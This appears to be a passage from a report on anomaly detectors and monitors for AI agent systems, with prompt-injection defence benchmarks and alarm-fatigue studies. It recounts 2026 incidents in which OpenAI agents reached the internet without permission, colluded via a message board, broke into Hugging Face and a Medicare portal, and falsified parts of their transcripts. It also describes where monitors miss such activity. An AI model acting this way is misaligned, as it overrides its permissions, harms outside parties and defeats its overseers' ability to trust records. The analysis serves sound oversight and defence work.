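The filter probably made more mistakes than the anomaly detector because it had less information. It evaluated a short memory without the original conversation or the question, and did so again each time the agent retrieved that memory. It dropped the memories it rejected an average of 2.4 times each. Bhowmik suggests giving the filter the question and the original turn, but did not test this.

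An earlier version of the study reported that the filter lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. But the filtered agent in that version answered with a different model from the undefended one, which alone accounted for 2.9 of those points. Published accuracy losses for other defences could contain the same mistake if their tests changed the model along with the defence.

### Limits that need no detector

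An operator can avoid false alarms altogether by restricting what agents may read or do. In one of the defences that Hagag and colleagues tested, a second model without tools reads all untrusted content and writes a summary. The model that acts sees only this summary.

With GPT-5.4, the completion rate for harmless browsing tasks fell from 90.5% (interval 77.9% to 96.2%) to 80.8% (68.1% to 89.2%). These intervals overlap, and the difference could be due to chance. The programming tasks give firmer evidence because the agents attempted the same 50 tasks under both conditions. Their success rate fell by 9.2 percentage points (interval 4.5 to 14.0). The summaries left out details that the agents needed, so performance on harmless tasks fell whether or not anything looked suspicious.

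In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in banking, travel and office work, to compare detectors and restrictions. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | What it does | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| ProtectAI | Detects planted instructions | 40.6% | 6.8% |
| PIGuard | Detects planted instructions | 43.3% | 0.9% |
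| IsolateGPT | Keeps applications in separate containers | 6.3% | 0% |
| CaMeL | Keeps untrusted content away from the model that plans | 30.0% | 0% |
| Progent | Checks each tool call against a list of permissions | 63.4% | 7.2% |
| AGENTSYS | Has isolated workers return data in a declared format | 64.4% | 0.8% |

In Wen and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL stopped every attack, but its agents completed only 29.97% of harmless tasks, less than half the undefended rate. They ran CaMeL themselves and had an interest in the outcome, because it competes with their own system. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model and may perform poorly when it has to follow a rigid plan. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how much CaMeL would reduce task completion with a stronger model or if its own developers ran it.

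The two detectors also lowered scores by more than 20 points, far more than the monitor in *ORBIT* did. One likely reason is that they screen the text an agent reads, so a false alarm can remove the hotel's address or price, and trying again won't bring it back. Bhowmik cites another AgentDojo test in which a detector's false alarms reduced GPT-4o's completion of harmless tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

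Wen and colleagues also tested a version of their system that cleaned every piece of outside text, as if a detector had raised an alarm each time. It let only 0.2% of attacks succeed, but completed only 50.9% of harmless tasks. The full system, which cleans text only after a checker blocks a risky tool call, completed 64.4% of harmless tasks and let 0.8% of attacks succeed. So a check can be worthwhile even in a system that relies mainly on isolation for protection.

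Whether a costly defence is worthwhile depends again on the base rate. Let b be the share of tasks that an attacker targets, M the loss from a successful attack, and v the value of a completed harmless task. By the figures in the table, switching from no defence to CaMeL loses about 0.336v per task and saves 0.307bM. When attacks are rare, the switch pays if

bM > 1.1v.

If attackers target one task in a thousand, M must be at least 1,100 times v. For a booking that saves its user €20 of effort, the possible loss must therefore be at least about €22,000. The same calculation for PIGuard gives about €14,000. Neither defence would be worth using to protect a €600 deposit, but either might be worth using for an agent that can empty a company's account.

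Isolation doesn't stop a worker agent from returning false data. In AGENTSYS, the main agent declares what a worker should return, such as a hotel's name and account number. If the worker took a thief's account number from the page, that number would still fit the declared format. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that text fields can still carry content an attacker controls. Confirming the account separately would catch the false number but delay deposits to every new hotel.

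Operators can place similar limits on the defending agent. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) let a language model investigate network attacks but carried out its decision only if it arrived in a fixed format and requested an action from an approved list. The system contained 13 of 18 simulated attacks. In four others, it rejected the model's report because the format was wrong. The limits restricted the damage a misled model could do, but they also made the system discard some of the model's work during attacks.

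### Alarm fatigue

People have worked with unreliable alarms for much longer in computer security. Large organisations run security operations centres, where analysts decide which alarms from the network deserve a response. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million alerts that one such centre logged over four years, or about 79,000 a day.

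*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21 from seven centres. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate, not a measured rate, and many of the alarms it counts were not errors by the software.

Many of these alarms are what one interviewee called benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects what it was set up to detect, but there is a legitimate reason for it. For example, a tool may raise an alarm about each outdated copy of Java at a company that has decided to keep them. Alahmadi and colleagues think this may explain why an earlier interview study found that analysts did not regard false positives as a major problem. In the travel team, an alarm about a first payment to an unfamiliar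 guesthouse would be a benign trigger. To reduce such alarms, the detector would need context, such as the user's request to stay there, rather than more accurate detection of unfamiliar accounts.

Analysts reported that they depend heavily on this kind of context. Several said they had lost time to harmless changes that nobody had told them about. In one centre, a surge of unusual traffic turned out to come from a new security tool that colleagues had installed.

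False alarms can also lead an organisation to give up automatic responses. In 2013, attackers stole customers' card data from the retailer Target. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, a newly installed tool detected the malware and analysts in Bangalore passed on the alarm, but the centre in Minneapolis took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had turned that function off. According to the study, most centres avoid automatic responses because, after frequent false alarms, they expect unnecessary disruption to the business.

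Some interviewees also described pressure to raise too many alarms. Analysts who monitor other companies' networks may fear being fined or seeming incompetent if they miss something, so they forward doubtful cases to the customer. A company that runs agents for the public could have the same motive to warn its users about everything, since a user who clicked "approve" shares the blame.

The interviews are good evidence of how analysts experience alarms, but not of how often fatigue leads them to miss an attack. The researchers recruited participants through senior managers, who may have chosen particular staff, and most of the centres were in Britain.

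### Ignoring alarms and trusting silence

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) measured these effects directly in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. They asked 32 students to keep a drifting target in place with a joystick while watching a gauge that was difficult to read. The students had to press a key when the gauge's value left a safe range, which happened in half of the 30-second trials. One group had no help, and the other three had an automatic alarm.

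One alarm was always right. Another sounded for every failure but also in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. A third never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told participants in advance which kind of error to expect. In the table, d′ measures how well participants distinguished failures from normal readings, where higher is better and 0 is guessing.

| Alarm | Average time to report a failure | d′ |
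|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 seconds | 3.03 |
| Always right | 0.42 seconds | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 seconds | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 0.88 seconds | 2.61 |

People whose alarm often sounded falsely were slower and less accurate than people with no alarm, even though their alarm had caught every failure.

The experiment separates two kinds of trust in an alarm. Compliance is acting on the alarm when it sounds, and reliance is getting on with other work while it is silent. Too little compliance produces the "cry wolf" effect, in which people respond late or not at all. People who rely on the alarm too much stop checking and overlook whatever it misses.

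Misses reduced reliance but not compliance. Participants whose alarm often missed failures watched the gauge themselves and accepted the alarm's silence in only 5% of the trials where it missed one. When it sounded, they responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as people with a perfect alarm.

False alarms made participants trust the alarm less, both when it sounded and when it was silent. They took 1.69 seconds to respond to true alarms, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They also watched the gauge while the alarm was silent, although this alarm never missed a failure, and they controlled the joystick less well. Despite this distrust, they still reported a failure after 35% of the false alarms.

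In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked people's eyes during simulated drone missions with alerts that were 60% reliable. Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alerts in that experiment drew people's eyes to the system gauges and away from their other tasks. Other experiments have found that misses can also reduce compliance, so the two kinds of trust may be less separate than these results suggest.

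The alarm in the student experiment went off in 80% of harmless trials, an extreme rate, and each group had only about eight people. The result shows that a bad enough alarm can do more harm than no alarm, but it doesn't show how high the false-alarm rate must be for that to happen.

### Asking the user

The students weren't trained operators, so ordinary users could well show the same slower responses and divided attention. But the students had advantages that users of an agent team may lack. They knew which kind of error to expect, they could check the gauge, and a green or red screen showed them after each trial whether they had been right. A user asked "Pay €600 to this account?" may have nothing to check the request against, and may not discover a mistake until they arrive at the hotel.

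This difference probably makes users too quick to assume that no alarm means no problem. A false alarm annoys them at once, while a missed theft may stay hidden for weeks, so they could learn to dismiss alarms long before they learn to doubt the absence of one. But users also know things that an analyst doesn't, such as whether they meant to book a hotel.

The earlier rule for when an alarm is worthwhile assumed that the user reads each question carefully. Suppose instead that users recognise a false payee with probability r when the system asks. With A as the cost of a needless question and M as the loss, asking is worthwhile when the probability of harm p satisfies

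p > A / (A + rM).

In the travel example, A was €3, M was €600, and p was 1.7% after an alarm, so asking the user is worth the cost only if r is above about 29%. If users approve nearly everything without reading, the system should block the payment or check the account by other means, because asking would only waste their time.

How often each person sees a question may matter more than what share of the questions are false. The detector in that example would trigger questions on about 57 of every 1,000 payments, only one of them a theft. Someone who makes ten bookings a year would get a question about once every two years, which is hardly enough to cause fatigue. A travel clerk who makes 50 bookings a day would get about three a day.

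Permission requests burden users more because the system sends them before every action of a certain type, suspicious or not. Asking about all 1,000 payments would cover every theft, whereas the detector would miss 4.6% of them. But users may read 57 questions more carefully than 1,000, and even a small gain in attention would make up for the missed thefts. If users recognised 60% of thefts when asked about every payment, the detector would stop more thefts as long as users recognised at least 63% of the thefts it flagged.

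### Whether explanations help

Explaining each alarm might raise r. Analysts want explanations, and Alahmadi and colleagues include explainability among the five properties of a useful alarm, but this doesn't prove that explanations lead to better decisions.

People can also judge alarms well without being able to explain how. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. They correctly judged whether there was a security problem in 83% of cases, but rarely gave a correct justification. Much of their skill may be familiarity with their own network, which is hard to pass on to a user in a written explanation.

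An explanation is most likely to help when it contains a fact the user can check. A user who reads "This account number came from hidden text on the hotel's page" has a reason to phone the hotel, while one who reads "unusual content, score 0.87" has nothing to check and must take the alarm on trust. A wrong explanation can mislead the user even when the alarm is right, as when the LumiMAS classifier misclassified attacks as hallucinations.

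To find out whether explanations improve users' judgement or only their confidence, researchers would have to attach them to false alarms as well as true ones. If users stopped more thefts without cancelling more legitimate bookings, their judgement would have improved. If they stopped more thefts but also cancelled more legitimate bookings, they might simply have become more willing to believe the alarm, and the operator could have had much the same effect by blocking more payments automatically.

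## Deployed detectors and reported incidents

Several companies run anomaly detectors or language-model overseers on deployed agents. Their documents describe what these detectors read and flag, but rarely include error rates.

### Google Cloud's detector

Google Cloud introduced Agent Anomaly Detection in April 2026 for companies that run agents on its platform. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*, the detector works alongside an older one that looks for conventional signs of intrusion, such as connections to known malicious addresses. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* lists five kinds of behaviour that the newer detector flags. The examples from the travel team are invented.

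| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | Unsafe or unintended use of tools, including after indirect prompt injection | The payment agent pays an account that came from hidden text |
| Abuse of identity and privileges | Actions an agent has no authority to take | The reader makes a payment in the payment agent's name |
| Cascading failures | Spreading faults, endless loops, repeated retries | The planner and reader send the same search back and forth |
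| Rogue agents | An agent that abandons its role or instructions | The checker starts making bookings |
| Resource exhaustion | Runaway use of computing power, tokens or bandwidth | The reader opens thousands of pages |

The detector reads logs and traces in OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording what software does. Customers must set their agents to record the text of prompts and replies, so a travel service's logs would contain its users' plans and perhaps their bank details.

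The analysis has three layers. The first uses simple statistical and machine-learning models to pick out unusual sessions. The second reasons about those sessions, gives a verdict and explains it in words. The third examines individual tool calls and their past parameters, and might reveal a payment to a new account. The false payee changes so little of the record that the first layer could easily pass over the session, and the second may then never examine it.

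Google runs the analysis separately from the agents so that it doesn't slow them down. It describes the result as "near real-time" but gives no figure for the delay. An alarm could help an operator recall a payment or protect the next user, but this design can't hold a payment until the check finishes.

To use the detector, a company has to apply through a form, switch it on for each agent and keep its logs in the United States. The agents must be built with Google's development kit for Python and run on Google's runtime. If the travel team's reader ran on another supplier's platform, the detector would cover only part of the team.

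The overview gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. Customers could estimate both from their own logs, but the companion detector makes this harder. It stores nothing unless it identifies an incident, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview*. This protects users' privacy, but it also means the detector has no record of the attacks it misses.

### OpenAI's monitors

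AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* describes a language-model overseer that OpenAI uses on its internal coding agents. It reads complete sessions, including the agents' written reasoning, and rates each session's severity within 30 minutes of its end. This is prompt for a ten-minute session, but a harmful action on the first day of a three-day session could go unrated for more than two days.

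*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed to work for very long periods after the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests hadn't captured. In one case, the model published its results on a public website, although OpenAI had told it to post them only to an internal channel. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the results and used them.

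OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was no longer enough, because each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. Its new monitor reads the entire sequence so far. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue. A false alarm causes little delay if the user is at the keyboard, but one that comes while the user is asleep could hold up the work until morning.

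To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and that it judged all the missed ones low in severity. It gives no numbers, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. The severity ratings are also open to question, because one missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop, and it did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions, but it doesn't say how many there were.

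In this account, published on 20 July, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access to the model. On the same day, its security staff found evidence that OpenAI agents in a different setting had broken into another company. OpenAI had monitored agents' reasoning mainly in internal coding, and less closely in research workloads such as training and testing.

### Incidents in 2026

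The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The table gives the dates of this breach and five other incidents. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the breach (August 2026), Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and, for the Australian case, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The last row is based on the Press Trust of India's report *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

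| Date | What OpenAI's agents did | Who noticed, and how | Delay | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Exchanged messages through an internal server and reached the internet | An OpenAI team observed some of the activity | About two weeks after the first message | Owners of six Hugging Face access tokens that the agents used |
| 19 June | Entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance | OpenAI, in a later review of past runs | About 54 days | The agency that runs the portal; OpenAI found no sign of access to patient records |
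| 26 June–5 July | Took control of the internal server | OpenAI's tools flagged network scanning, and later an outage | 1 day to the first alarm, 9 to the shutdown | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's anomaly detection | Probably 2 to 5 days | Hugging Face, which lost credentials, internal data and code |
| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual account activity | 5½ hours from the alarm until staff began stopping the runs | OpenAI, including its stored secrets |
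| 20 September | Contacted an outside chatbot during a training run | OpenAI, which stopped the run | Disclosed within 5 days | The chatbot's operator |

The Hugging Face incident is the clearest success for anomaly detection in the table. The company collects security signals from its systems and uses a language model to separate the real ones from the daily noise. Several signals together revealed the intrusion. The agents first extracted confidential data early on Saturday 11 July, and within half an hour they were sharing live credentials with one another. In a notice dated Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the breach "earlier this week", so detection probably took between two and five days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

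Its investigators then tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial language models, which wrongly blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Staff switched to an open model on their own computers and finished in hours what they would have expected to take days. An operator that uses another company's model to monitor its agents could meet the same obstacle during an attack, when the monitor has the most hostile text to process.

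### Alarms that didn't stop the agents

OpenAI received several warnings before the breach of Hugging Face began on 11 July. Around 26 May, one of its teams observed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about network scanning. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking skills, and found that the agents were using the internal server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the server had failed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew about, and evaluations resumed on 7 July.

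These warnings came 46, 14 and 6 days before the breach, so the main failure was in the response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concludes that OpenAI failed to act on several signs. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have prompted an earlier response, and reports that the leaders responsible for handling incidents weren't aware of the message board or its significance. The alarm of 27 June may have been easy to dismiss because the agents had been asked to practise hacking, and in that setting network scanning looks like the benign triggers that security analysts see every day.

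On 19 July, the tool raised another alarm at 12:03 UTC. The agents read 956 stored secrets at 14:43, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. The delay of about five and a half hours gave the agents plenty of time to act, though it may be reasonable for people investigating an ambiguous signal.

Nobody had yet connected this activity with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to replace them. As Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials. This was nine days after the breach began, and Hugging Face's own detection supplied part of the evidence. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its agents' role the next day.

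OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to training and evaluations, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. It wants staff to be notified within 30 minutes of a monitor finding concerning activity. If the teams on call can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, the default when staff were unsure had been to let the evaluation continue. The new rule makes sense if a pause does far less harm than a breach and false alarms don't become so frequent that staff learn to dismiss them.

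OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents had been active on the message board since 8 July. But OpenAI improved its detection methods after studying this incident, so the claim describes performance on a known case. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary training runs. An earlier alarm would have helped only if someone had acted on it, which is doubtful given the alarm of 27 June.

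### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the dates the investigators were to examine. OpenAI's own investigation process was also out of scope, so the timeline of its internal alarms relies on the company's own account.

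The investigators also found that agents had successfully falsified some part of the record in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. This is a problem for any detector that relies on transcripts. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read, but the two statements may refer to different records. Either way, an overseer is safer with a log that the agent can't write to, such as a gateway's record of tool calls.

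METR's investigators had only a few weeks to get through more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. An operator who has to decide within 30 minutes would depend on such help even more.

### Eighty-three days in Australia

In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test gained access to non-public files. No alarm drew attention to this at the time, and Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, didn't notice. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an official investigation will examine why. Documents released to the Australian parliament in November show how the delay built up.

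| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it | About 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 29 days |
| From the email to the first time staff looked at it | About 1½ days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office and national cyber officials | 9 days |

News reports, including Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, give the time between the access and the email as 84 days. That figure runs from 18 June, the American date of the access, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, the gap was about 83 days.

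A faster detector at OpenAI could have shortened only the time before the company found the incident. More than a third of the 83 days passed after that, a gap that OpenAI attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The warning then went to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day and that often received hoaxes, which make a true report hard to pick out, just as false alarms do with a true alarm.

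OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records or personal information. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* lists three other government systems that the agent may have affected, though officials hadn't confirmed this at the time. The people whose data these systems hold had never chosen to use an OpenAI agent.

### Harm that no single agent causes

About 1,200 agents took part in the July message board, and much of what they achieved depended on cooperation. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats harm from interaction as a separate class of anomaly. (AgentOps is the work of running and maintaining agent systems.) These "emergent anomalies" result from complex interactions and can't be attributed to any one agent. Every agent may stay within its own limits, as the two hotels' pricing agents did. In August 2025, the survey found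 that industry had no effective method for detecting such anomalies.

Companies now offer detectors that they say cover part of this problem. Google's detector has a category for cascading failures, but most of the examples Google gives are loops and retries, and the survey had already described endless loops as easy to find in logs. OpenAI's new monitor for long-running models follows one session at a time. Before the breach, OpenAI's tools raised alarms about network scanning and an outage, but it was people who noticed the message board. OpenAI has since begun writing rules for escalating cases of unauthorised coordination between agents.

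Laboratory results are mixed. CDA caught most rule violations in groups of agents, while the monitors in *ORBIT* did not reduce attacks by two colluding agents. Neither Google nor OpenAI has published rates of interaction harm in deployed systems. The survey's finding therefore still seems to hold for such systems, although a lack of products that address the problem is no longer the reason.

The July breach also shows why some laboratory designs might fail. By the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of agents then active on the message board were taking part in the attack. BlindGuard's scores reverse once most of a team is compromised, so it would probably have flagged the few agents that stayed out. OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had already become more common while it was training the model behind most of the attack, so a detector that learned normal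 behaviour from earlier runs could also have failed.

Most laboratory tests also begin with an attacker who plants an instruction or takes over an agent. No outside attacker started the incidents at Hugging Face and Medicare, so a detector trained to recognise planted text would have had little to find. OpenAI traces the Hugging Face incident partly to tasks that were impossible to solve. In the Medicare incident, the agent had been blocked repeatedly while looking for statistics.

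### What incident reports leave out

These cases show that detectors and their operators miss serious incidents, sometimes for weeks. Readers can't calculate a detection rate from them, because nobody reports undiscovered incidents and operators have little reason to publicise every incident they stop. Two operators with very different detectors could therefore have the same public record.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
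|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 100 | 100 |
| Caught and stopped without publicity | 90 | 10 |
| Missed, but made public later | 5 | 5 |
| Missed and never discovered | 5 | 85 |

The public would read about five failures at each company, although A detects 90% of harmful runs and B only 10%.

Reported delays are misleading for the same reason. An incident that began in June and was still undiscovered in December would have lasted longer than any in the table of incidents, but it can't appear there. Incidents that were caught quickly are missing too, so the typical delay could be longer or shorter than those reported.

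Which incidents are reported also depends on who chooses to disclose them. All six rows concern OpenAI's agents, but that doesn't show that other companies' agents behave better. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Without the number of runs, we can't calculate a rate from these incidents either. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment together with six reports. These initially didn't include the Medicare case, which had an outside victim. Tom's Hardware attributes the omission to a slower procedure for incidents that affect outsiders.

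Investigators face a similar pressure. METR acknowledges that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting researchers back. It says this influenced some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

Incident reports don't show what share of failures monitors catch, but operators could estimate it with tests. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test its controls. If it planted 200 imitation attacks and its monitors caught 150, the detection rate for attacks of that kind would be 75%. Random audits of runs without alarms could reveal failures that nobody thought to imitate, but they need to be very large when failures are rare. OpenAI found the Medicare case while reviewing billions of runs. If one run in a million were harmful, a billion runs would contain about 1,000 harmful ones, but an auditor would have to examine about three million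 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### From detection to protection

The delays of hours and weeks differ sharply from the results in *StepShield*, where the language-model judge caught 85% of harmful runs early. But that judge examined every step, and the test counted an alarm as a success as soon as the judge raised it. In 2026, some monitors didn't cover the runs in question, and staff didn't always act on the alarms they received.

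A simple calculation shows how much these differences can matter. Let c be the share of harmful runs that a monitor covers, D its detection rate on them, and a the share of correct alarms on which someone acts in time. If the three are independent, the share of harmful runs that the operator stops is

c × D × a.

In an invented example, monitoring covers 60% of harmful runs, the detector flags 95% of those, and the operator acts in time on 50% of the correct alarms, so the operator stops 28.5% of harmful runs. A perfect detector would raise this only to 30%. With the original detector, acting in time on every correct alarm would raise it to 57%, and covering every run as well would raise it to 95%.
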